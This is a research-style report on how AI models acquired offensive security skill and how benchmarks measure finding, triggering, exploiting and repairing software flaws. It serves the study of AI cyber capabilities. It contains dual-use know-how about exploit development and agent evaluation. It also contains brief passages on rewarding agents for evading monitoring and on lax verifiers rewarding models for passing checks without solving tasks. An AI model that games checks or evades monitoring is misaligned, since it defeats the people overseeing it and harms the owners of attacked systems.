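### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

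Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview is the boldest claim that coding skill transfers to security. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks, and the model's security skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a "striking leap" in cyber capabilities. It describes training on web text, other datasets and synthetic data, followed by substantial post-training to make the model behave according to Anthropic's stated values. That description does not specify whether the training included security tasks.

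The strength of the claim depends on what counts as a security task, since some ordinary bug reports concern security flaws. A model with no training in writing exploits could still have had a good deal of practice at fixing vulnerabilities. It is also unclear whether Anthropic reused any of the exercises from the Sonnet 4.5 work for Mythos Preview.

Beren Millidge, who works on post-training, suspects that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Mythos Preview directly on cyberattacks, though he calls this speculation and says he has no inside information. He argues mainly that security suits reinforcement learning almost perfectly, because there is an immense variety of open-source software online to attack, checking whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one, and Anthropic already had the necessary infrastructure from training coding agents. He adds that Anthropic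 had experience building security tests for its safety evaluations and could have turned such tests into training exercises.

He also points to Mythos Preview's scores, which show huge gains in security, substantial gains in software engineering and smaller ones in most other areas. In his experience, a sudden rise in a single skill usually comes from targeted training, while larger models and more general training bring broad but modest gains. He also attributes the model's jump on a test of long-text navigation to targeted training.

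That inference is reasonable but not very certain. Other evidence shows that Mythos Preview leads in general ability as well as on Epoch AI's cyber index. Because an exploit requires many successful steps, modest gains at each step can compound into a large jump in finished exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls Mythos Preview a step-change over earlier models, but either kind of training could have produced that result.

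Both accounts say that programming skill contributed to the model's security skill, but they differ on how much. Millidge thinks it was necessary because it gave the model the occasional early successes that reinforcement learning on attacks requires, but that it accounts for little of the final skill. Anthropic describes it as largely sufficient, together with better reasoning and autonomy.

If Anthropic is right, a model that matches Mythos Preview in coding and reasoning should come close to it in security without any security training. Millidge's account implies that such a model would fall well short and that, given enough security training, a smaller model should be able to catch up. He expects open models to reach similar cyberattack skill within about a year.

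That forecast won't settle the question even if it comes true. Cheng and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, expected models at the level of Mythos to become widely available within 6 to 12 months of May 2026, and general progress alone could bring that about. An open model that caught up in security but stayed far behind in coding would be much better evidence for Millidge.

### Claude Opus 5 as a partial test

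Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, is the closest thing to a test of these predictions. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. Opus 5 still improved substantially on them. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 adds that any security skill "likely reflects general capability gains".

Opus 5 was at or near the top in coding. On CursorBench, a programming test, it came within half a percentage point of the best score by Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable model on general release. Anthropic also developed a security test from OSS-Fuzz, a collection of open-source targets. On that test, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities about as successfully as Mythos 5, a more restricted model that followed Mythos Preview, but was far worse at turning them into exploits.

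This split is consistent with the skills used in ordinary programming. A model that understands a program well enough to repair it can often see where the program goes wrong, but controlling the failure requires techniques that ordinary programmers seldom use. The result is decent evidence that general training improves a model's ability to find flaws, but it casts doubt on the idea that such training improves its ability to exploit them to the same degree.

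This doubt is unproven, because Anthropic doesn't say that it trained Mythos 5 to write exploits. Mythos 5 may simply be a larger model, and size may matter more for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Refusals could also have lowered Opus 5's exploitation score, or Anthropic may have suppressed the skill, as it tried to do with Opus 4.7. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and it has an interest in showing that a model it sells to the public is weak at attacks.

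Even if security training explains Mythos 5's lead, Mythos Preview may not have had the same training, since Anthropic could have introduced it between the two models.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

A developer could settle much of this with one additional training run. It would start with two copies of the same model, taken before post-training. The developer would train one copy on the full set of tasks, including exercises in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. For the other, it would replace every security task, including any among the ordinary bug reports, with other software tasks to keep the amount of training equal. It would then run the security tests on both copies under the same conditions, before any refusal training.

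The copies should score about equally if general training is enough, but the copy without security practice should be much worse at exploitation if Millidge is right. A result like Opus 5's, with similar scores for finding flaws and a wide gap in exploiting them, would mean that general training is enough for finding flaws but not for exploiting them. Giving a smaller model the same security exercises would test Millidge's further claim that suitable training matters more than size.

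Only a few companies could run this experiment at the scale of Mythos Preview, and it would be expensive. A cheaper test would compare the security scores of versions of one model saved at different points in post-training. If the scores rose while the model was being trained only on ordinary software tasks, that would be evidence of transfer. Anthropic already tests several versions of each model during training for its risk assessments, so it may have some of the necessary scores. To interpret them, outsiders would also need to know what the model was trained on between versions.

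## Automatic checking and what progress in science implies for security

Millidge's case for training directly on attacks rests largely on how easily a computer can check whether an attack worked. Automatic checking is also easy in much of software engineering and part of mathematics, but not in most of science. If agents improve because their work is easy to check, results in mathematics are a better guide to exploit writing than results in open-ended research, and some parts of security should advance much faster than others.

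### Reward in training, retries at work

A verifier is a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded, without human judgement. During training, it supplies the reward. A developer can have a model make millions of attempts at exercises that come with a test suite or a flag, because nobody has to mark each attempt. A program can also discard failed attempts from the data used for training by imitation, as Zhuo and colleagues did with their simulated runs.

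METR similarly argues that benchmark tasks nearly always take little effort to run and score, so developers can easily raise the scores through reinforcement learning. It therefore expects real work to be harder for models than benchmarks in the same field. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it is hard to test because fields where work is hard to score have few benchmarks that could show how slowly they advance.

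A verifier also helps an agent while it works, by letting it try, check and try again. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success. With a perfect verifier, an agent that makes 50 independent attempts finds at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Without a verifier, the agent can't tell which attempt to keep, and a random choice is right 5% of the time. If the answers are short, the agent can pick the most common one, which works only when the right answer comes up more often than any wrong one. This method is hard to apply to exploits or proofs, because two correct ones rarely look alike.

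The verifier also has to be reliable. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. An agent that stops at the first accepted attempt is then right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a model solves a task on a fraction p of its attempts, and a verifier accepts every correct attempt and a fraction f of the incorrect ones. With p = 5%, 84% of the accepted attempts are correct if f is 1%, and 34% if f is 10%. More attempts don't raise this share, because false successes increase in proportion to real ones. Harder tasks need a stricter verifier. With p = 0.5%, only a third of the accepted attempts are correct even if f is 1%. If accepted attempts are rewarded in training, the same share of rewards goes to correct attempts, so a model trained on hard tasks with a lax verifier mostly learns to pass the check without solving the task.

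Cost matters for a similar reason. If an attempt costs c, checking it costs v, and it succeeds with probability p, a success costs (c + v)/p on average. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, puts the average run on its security tasks at around $10. At that price, a success costs $200 if p = 5% and checking is free. If an expert had to spend $400 worth of time checking each attempt, a success would cost $8,200.

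### What larger token budgets bought

McFadyen and colleagues directly tested how much retrying helps. On five of their seven benchmarks, an agent could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In half the runs it learned whether each answer was correct (or, in the medical test, how many marks it earned), and in the other half it learned only that the program had saved the answer. Gains in the table are averages over six models, in percentage points except for HealthBench's gain from a larger budget, which is in that benchmark's own scoring points.

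| Benchmark | Check | Usual budget and largest budget, in tokens | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmitting, with and without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Tests | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 12.4, 8.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Tests | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 16.0, 12.7 |
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | Reference program | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 7.5, 5.3 |
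| Humanity's Last Exam | A second model with the reference answer | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 25.2, 9.3 |
| HealthBench | A second model with physicians' criteria | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 15.7, 12.7 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference only on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, and on SWE-Bench Pro. The agents had no tools for the exam questions, so they could hardly check their own answers. When told that an answer was wrong, they could try another, and they typically needed 12 or 13 submissions to get most of the benefit. This works only because somebody already knows the answer. On Terminal-Bench, an agent can run its own code and see the result, which may be why outside feedback added less. The FrontierMath sample was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

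McFadyen and colleagues normally credited a run if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. Scores fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct patch kept it.

Splitting one budget among ten separate attempts had a similarly uneven effect. The average score rose from 0.50 to 0.78 on HealthBench but only from 0.67 to 0.70 on SWE-Bench Pro. The 0.78 on HealthBench counts the best of ten medical answers, and a patient wouldn't know which answer was best.

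AISI's summary of this work, *More compute, more capability*, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from one million to ten million tokens. This is compatible with the tiny software gains in the table, which start from budgets that were already large. In software, then, agents get most of the benefit of extra tokens within the usual limits, but this wasn't true in security. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks only when they had more than ten million tokens, and for all ten models the success rate was still rising at 50 million. The security runs always included feedback on whether a flag was correct, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the feedback.

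Success on the security tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model goes from 5% at two million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens.

AISI also compared the time a skilled person takes on a task with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 capture-the-flag tasks. Both sets follow a power law, with tokens proportional to human time raised to an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs 1.6 times the tokens at an exponent of 0.7 and twice the tokens at 1.0.

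AISI's round figures imply faster growth than that. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week's work billions. From a minute to an hour, human time grows 60-fold, but tokens grow several hundredfold or more. The figures fit better if human time grows as tokens to the power 0.7, rather than the reverse, so that tokens grow as human time to the power 1.4. AISI's time horizons also support this reading. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the 80% horizon of the best models rose from roughly two hours to 14. That is a sevenfold increase in horizon for a 20-fold increase in tokens, an exponent of about 0.65. AISI described the full analysis as forthcoming, so this reading remains a guess.

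A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones takes an expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it estimated that time horizons in security double every 4.7 months. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

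AISI thinks that extra computation helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes. The results on HealthBench and the security tasks fit that view well. Humanity's Last Exam fits it less well, because scores rose by 8.3 points with a larger budget even without feedback.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the strictest verifier of any science, the proof checker. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small core program called the kernel checks the proofs. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom used Lean to test agents on unsolved problems. Bloom runs a website that collects questions posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He chose 68 conjectures important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The agent had one attempt at each, with $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove either the conjecture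 or its negation.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. The checking program is designed to withstand cheating by an agent. It recompiles the proof in isolation, requires the theorem to match a trusted copy exactly, allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. Because false successes are unlikely, even a 3% success rate is useful. Nobody had to read the 66 failures, and each solution cost roughly $10,000.

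Less systematic attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five conjectures, for more than $220,000. One was a question from 1931 about how large the numbers in a set must be if all its subsets have different sums. Astra found a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture in two of four attempts, and proved two other conjectures in one of three attempts each. If the true success rate for such a problem is one in three, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 70% of the time. But Astra failed to resolve 56 of the remaining conjectures in a total of 172 completed attempts. A verifier lets an agent use repeated attempts to take advantage of a small chance of success, but it doesn't help if the agent has no chance of solving the problem.

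Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, many of them in a large release by OpenAI.

That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, all from an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If each group answers one problem, the model produced a result worth publishing on about 9% of the problems. Most results followed one fixed procedure, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists exceptions, including work on the Riemann zeta function and a case of the Hodge conjecture.

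It is only partly known how much of this is right. Techno-Science reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, relaying a report by Retraction Watch, says an OpenAI representative put the share released without full verification at about 50%. The two figures probably measure different things. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Those 17 are a little over 2% of the release, but independent review had barely begun, so the share with errors could be much higher. Lean's kernel would reject a proof that depended on a sign error like the one in the withdrawn manuscripts.

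News outlets disagree about whether the advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted backed its results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the group confirmed them, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says it has not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible because OpenAI itself said that much of the work was not fully verified.

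After a proof passes in Lean, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about ten earlier results from OpenAI. For example, one Erdős problem uses the word "density", which has several meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier system that disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, while the claim remains open under a third.

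Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had only found published solutions he didn't know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

A correct proof also doesn't show how the model produced it. Engadget reports that OpenAI did not publish its prompts, and that MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that claims about a single agent solving problems in one go should count as unverified until others can repeat them with the model. The Erdős benchmark is smaller but much better evidence of what an agent can do unaided, because an outside organisation fixed the problems and the budget in advance and reported the failures.

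### Research that needs a judge

Most research has no automatic checker like Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was designed for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate computing budget. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results as they would a conference submission.

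Both rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature and done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' initial hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but they dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. One agent tried a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called a "huge leap".

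The agents did have something like a verifier, a second copy of the model that reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When one outside reviewing tool was more lenient than the others, the agents relied too much on its verdict.

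Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case a developer could use the models' judgements as a reward. But they also point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, whereas all 66 of Astra's failed attempts on the Erdős conjectures ran until the budget was exhausted. The comparison isn't clean because the models and scaffolds differed, but it is consistent with the idea that a definite target gives an agent a reason to keep searching, and that without one it can convince itself to stop.

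Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex failed in much the same ways. But both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the results may understate what the best agents can do.

Experiments partly serve as a verifier for laboratory science because they can contradict a hypothesis, but they are slow and can give wrong results. If each test takes two weeks and succeeds 5% of the time, running 50 tests in sequence takes almost two years, and running them in parallel takes 50 sets of equipment. A contaminated sample can also look like a success, so other laboratories have to repeat the work. Agents can speed up the reading, planning and analysis around an experiment, but fast progress in mathematics is weak evidence for equally fast progress in the laboratory.

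### Which parts of security have a checker

Exploit writing is the part of security closest to formal mathematics, because an exploit can be checked with little effort and a definite result. An input that crashes a program is a counterexample to the claim that the program handles every input safely.

Security may be an even more favourable field for agents than mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that the vast majority of open problems in mathematics call for a general proof rather than an object that a computer can test. The search for memory flaws and exploits is almost entirely a search for such objects. A computer can also run an exploit directly, whereas an agent must first translate a mathematical argument into Lean, and may fail at this even when it has the right idea.

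Astra found two solutions where the previous models found none, which is therefore some reason to expect sudden gains in exploit writing too. The evidence is only modest because fields whose results are checked in the same way may still require different knowledge.

A claim that a program has no flaws is much harder to check than a claim that it has one. Failed attacks are weak evidence of security, so an agent that tries a few and declares the program secure makes the same mistake as the agent that gave up on all signals after trying a few. Formal proofs about programs exist, but someone has to define exactly what "secure" means, and if that definition is wrong, the proof doesn't show that the program is safe.

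Deciding which flaws matter is closer to reviewing research. A crash doesn't show whether an attacker could reach the flaw in a normal installation, or how much harm an attack would do to the owner. The agents in the research experiment were poor at this sort of ranking, giving serious objections no more weight than trivial ones. The number of findings makes the task harder. The AI tools in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) reported 1.21 to 7.85 findings for each known vulnerability they matched, though an unmatched finding isn't necessarily false.

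Investigating an attack after the event also lacks a simple check like recovering a flag, so an agent may not detect that its plausible account of an intrusion is wrong. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared agents on Cybench, where they recover flags, and on BOTS v1, where they investigate security records. On Cybench, success rose with spending. On BOTS v1, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, used about a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek models, and extra searches often came after an agent had already missed the crucial evidence.

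An intruder who wants to stay hidden has a similar problem, because defenders who don't respond to a break-in may have missed it or may be watching. A developer could put monitoring software on a simulated network and reward an agent for setting off no alarms. This would automatically check only whether the agent evades that software, and success might not carry over to a network with different tools and attentive staff.

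Cheap checking doesn't consistently favour attackers, since defenders can check their patches automatically too.

### Where the comparison with proofs breaks down

A failed proof costs only computing time, but a failed attack on a live system can crash the target or alert its owner. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads with probability d to a discovery that ends the attack. The chance of succeeding before discovery is then

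p / (p + (1 − p)d),

the same formula as for an unreliable verifier. With p = 5% and d = 10%, it is 34%, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the software avoids most of this risk, so the comparison with proofs holds better for widely available programs than for one organisation's internal systems.

A proof also stays valid, so anyone can rerun the check in Lean years later and get the same result. An exploit may work on only one version of a program, in one configuration, and only until somebody installs the patch, so a check on it is reliable only for the system on which it ran.

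Attackers can ignore much of what slows mathematicians down, because they don't need a result to be new, elegant or even comprehensible. GPT-5's rediscovery of published solutions was an embarrassment in mathematics, but an agent that finds a published exploit for an unpatched system, as Rohlf thought GPT-4 had done in 2024, still gives an attacker what they need.

Defenders, like mathematicians, need experts to review AI output that can't be fully checked automatically. In a recent contest described by Adamczewski and Bloom, 30 expert referees helped review 39 proofs that AI had written in ordinary language, with two or three referees for each proof. The maintainers of an open-source project seldom have that many reviewers. When they receive hundreds of reports from agents, they can use working proofs of concept to confirm which flaws are real, but they still have to decide what to repair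 first and whether each repair is sound.

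## Finding, exploiting and repairing flaws in code

Security specialists often start with only the code, whereas a programmer fixing a reported bug has a description of the problem. The specialists have to find a flaw, trigger it, determine whether an attacker could use it, and repair it. Each step takes some ordinary programming skill, and benchmarks that measure the steps separately give an idea of which ones require more than that.

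### Noticing a flaw

Lunary, a platform for AI developers, once let a logged-in customer delete another customer's project because the code never checked who owned it. Such a flaw doesn't cause a crash or make the ordinary tests fail. To notice it, an agent has to read the code well, which programming practice teaches, and also recognize that a check is missing.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on this flaw and 39 others in 25 real systems. Companies had paid between $10 and $30,485 for reports of these flaws. For the detection tasks, agents received the code, a running copy of the system and any necessary logins, but no hint. With up to three attempts per task, the best agent, OpenAI's o3 in Codex, succeeded on 12.5% of these tasks, and two agents found nothing. When the agents had the full bug report and only needed to write the exploit, they succeeded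 on 32.5% to 67.5% of tasks.

Telling the agents only the general category of a flaw, such as a missing permission check, raised the total bounties on the flaws they found from $9,700 to $18,705. The standard list has fewer than 1,000 categories, so an agent could in principle work through them one at a time.

The detection scores are probably somewhat too low. The evaluators could credit only flaws on their own list or visible damage to the running system, so an agent might get no credit for finding a new flaw. OpenAI's o3 in Codex also refused to proceed 14.1% of the time. But it exploited 47.5% of the flaws when it had the report, and neither problem seems large enough to explain the gap between that score and its detection score.

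Agents have since become much better at finding flaws, at least where a crash reveals them. Shi and colleagues gave agents only a program's code and asked them to produce an input that crashes it. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 30.2% of an initial 615 tasks. On an expanded set of 920 tasks, with the same limits on time and money, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 67.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 39.7%, or 66.3% without a spending limit.

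However, agents often found a different flaw from the one the evaluators intended. GPT-5.4 found and repaired some flaw in 65.9% of the tasks, but its patch also stopped the original crash in only 22.2%. The test counts any flaw as a success, which is a suitable measure for an attacker, who needs only one. A defender wants to find all of them, and the 65.9% score is weak evidence of how many an agent would miss.

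Shi and colleagues also examined 200 runs by Opus 4.5. In some failed runs, the agent had found the vulnerable part of the code but couldn't trace how outside data would reach it. In others, it lacked specialist knowledge, for example of cryptography or of programs that imitate a processor. More programming practice should help agents trace data, but it would help with the missing knowledge only if it covered those subjects.

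### Triggering it

The main task in CyberGym isolates this step fairly well, because the agent is given a description of the flaw and its approximate location. The agent still has to write an input that gets through every earlier part of the program and triggers the flaw. CyberGym cites an earlier study in which security experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

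*CyberGym* reports that models specially trained on software repair solved at most 2% of its tasks in 2025, even though the habits learned from software practice should help a good deal here. The paper's explanation is that a software repair often needs only a local change, whereas an agent building a proof of concept must understand the whole route from the program's entry point to the flaw. Like Zhuo and colleagues' results for software models, this result may be weak evidence about large general models.

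Among those models, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest success rate without extended reasoning, at 17.9%. Extended reasoning improved its rate only slightly but raised GPT-5's from 7.7% to 22.0%. The agents mostly solved tasks that needed few steps and short inputs. The runs and a follow-up search still turned up 34 zero-day vulnerabilities in open-source projects.

In 2026, NVIDIA's general agent solved 86.8% of CyberGym with GPT-5.5, so the benchmark is close to saturated. CyberGym's vulnerabilities became public between 2017 and April 2025, and the training data of newer models may describe many of them. Shi and colleagues checked for this effect on their own tasks, which come from the same kind of source. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 19.4% of flaws disclosed before its training data ended and 18.8% of those disclosed later, so memorization probably contributed little. For GPT-5.2, the figures were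 21.7% and 13.0%. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is large enough that memorization remains a possible explanation.

### From a crash to control

To exploit a flaw, an agent must make the program misbehave in a particular way, not just crash it. The agent has to work out how the program arranges its data in memory while running, use the flaw to read or change some of that data, and build on this until the program runs commands the agent chooses. Programming languages and compilers exist partly so that programmers don't have to think about these details of memory. Modern systems also have defences, such as placing code and data at unpredictable addresses, or confining a risky component to a sandbox, a walled-off area of memory.

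*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides this process into 16 levels, grouped into five tiers. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and leaves V8's normal defences on.

| Tier | What the agent has achieved |
|---|---|
| 5 | Its input reaches the code that the patch changed |
| 4 | Its input triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the vulnerable version but not the repaired one |
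| 3 | It can read or change memory inside V8's sandbox |
| 2 | It can read or change memory outside the sandbox, or learn where the program keeps things there |
| 1 | It controls what the program does next and, at the highest level, runs its own code |

The agent receives the source code, debugging tools and the patch, and has 300 turns. Programs check every level, using fresh random values for the memory tiers so that an agent can't pass by printing an expected answer or reusing an old address.

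The eight publicly available models reached the patched code for nearly every flaw and often produced crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 got beyond the sandbox and ran its own code, which it did for one flaw using OpenAI's scaffold. Claude Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran its own code for 18 of the 41 flaws. Cheng and colleagues, who ran the Claude models for this test, report 21 when they include runs with added prompts about pacing. They also credit a rival model with two flaws rather than one. They wrote a week after the paper's date, so the public results may have changed in between.

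The weaker models' success depended heavily on the kind of flaw. They gained some control over memory through certain flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a compact format for programs on web pages, but none through flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript as it runs. Exploiting these compiler flaws requires reasoning about several stages of optimisation and their timing. Mythos Preview succeeded on both kinds.

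One of Mythos Preview's exploits is hard to explain as recall from training data. It worked almost always, while publicly known exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. Lee knew of no public information on the technique it used. He had discussed the technique privately with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

OpenAI has since reported that its own model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses published flaws whose patches the agent can read. If other evaluators confirm the score, the benchmark will have gone from nearly impossible for public models to saturated within months.

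### A wider range of targets

ExploitGym, the collection of 898 vulnerabilities by Wang and colleagues, covers ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and V8. The agent is given a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It must run code with privileges it shouldn't have and retrieve a secret flag. In the main test, each agent had two hours and the standard defences were off.

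| Model | Programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total | Flags by any route | Total with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
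| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

The totals count only exploits of the intended flaw. Agents often captured the flag through a different flaw, usually a more powerful one they found nearby. If those captures are also counted, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 almost disappears. GPT-5.5 also exploited nearly twice as many kernel flaws as Mythos Preview. Wang and colleagues consider these the hardest to exploit because other activity keeps rearranging the kernel's memory and a crash leaves little information behind.

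For the last column, the evaluators repeated only the successful attacks, with the defences switched on. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 29% of its targets, GPT-5.5 on 18% and GPT-5.4 on 6%. Some of the failures may be due to chance, since an agent can fail a task it solved before. But stronger models succeeded again much more often, and this matters more for real attacks than the totals, because the defences are normally on.

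GPT-5.4 began one run with a five-line input that crashed only a developer version of V8 and caused a harmless error in the released version. The agent worked out what made the flaw possible and found another way to reach it that did affect the released version. Programmers reason similarly when they trace the cause of a bug behind a misleading error message, but their work has no counterpart to the later steps, in which the agent took control of memory. The exploit no longer worked with the defences on.

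In a longer test, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still exploiting more vulnerabilities near the end of six hours. Across all runs, the models exploited 239 of the vulnerabilities, about 50% more than Mythos Preview did in two hours. Different models therefore solved partly different tasks, so any single model's score understates what someone with access to several could do.

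Mythos Preview scored 18 out of 41 in ExploitBench but exploited only 17 of 185 V8 flaws in ExploitGym with the defences on. Differences between the benchmarks may explain the gap. ExploitBench supplies the patch and allowed three trials. Its flaws also come from a public tracker of V8 exploits, while many of those in ExploitGym come from automated testing, which often finds crashes that nobody could exploit. The percentage of vulnerabilities exploited therefore depends heavily on how they were chosen.

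### Finding and exploiting together

Cheng and colleagues also measured how much money agents could take by exploiting flaws. They tested Claude models on 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. The agents had to find each flaw and exploit it in a simulation. With eight attempts per contract, Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model, and was the only one to succeed on all 12. Total takings for Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5 have doubled every 0.7 months. However, one or two contracts that hold a lot of money can dominate the total, so a model that solves one more task may appear to have improved enormously.

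The tests so far all use known flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes a harder kind of test, FrontierCyber, in which the agent gets current software or hardware and a goal, with no planted flaw. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
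|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones, so the labels don't seem to predict well what is hard for a model. The overall increase is still large, and Astra found zero-days that Sol had missed. One let it run code on the server of a widely used database. Another was in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape.

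In the third example, Astra found that on an up-to-date mobile device, an app with permission to read text messages could also change and delete them. This flaw did not involve memory. It resembles the Lunary flaw, a missing check that would not show up as a crash, but here Astra had to take the system's components apart to work out how the system worked.

On a separate set of short challenges, Astra's average success rose from 85% to 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, but its score for evading detection was almost the same as Sol's, at 52% against 51%. Evasion is harder to check automatically, which may be why Astra improved less there.

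### Repairing a flaw that someone has pointed out

Repairing a flaw that has already been described is much like a SWE-bench task. Adding one condition to a database command fixed the Lunary flaw by limiting deletions to the user's own organisation. In the tasks by Shi and colleagues, the median program has about 613,000 lines, while the median patch changes seven lines in one file. An agent that receives a crash report with the exact location doesn't have to do most of the search.

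In 2025, o3 and o4-mini in Codex each repaired 90% of the BountyBench flaws, and Claude Code repaired 87.5%. These agents had details of each flaw, and each patch had to block a known exploit without breaking the system. The five agents with a simpler scaffold repaired only 35% to 60%, though they exploited about as many flaws as Codex and Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools for reading and editing files help agents write patches but are of little use for writing exploits.

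Newer models score about the same on a much larger set of flaws. When Shi and colleagues supplied the crash, GPT-5.4 repaired 87.1% of the flaws, Opus 4.6 84.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 83.0%. When GPT-5.4 had to find the flaw first, it repaired about 97% of those it triggered. This rate is higher partly because the flaws an agent can find on its own tend to be ones it understands. GPT-5.4 also had to stop only the crash it had produced itself.

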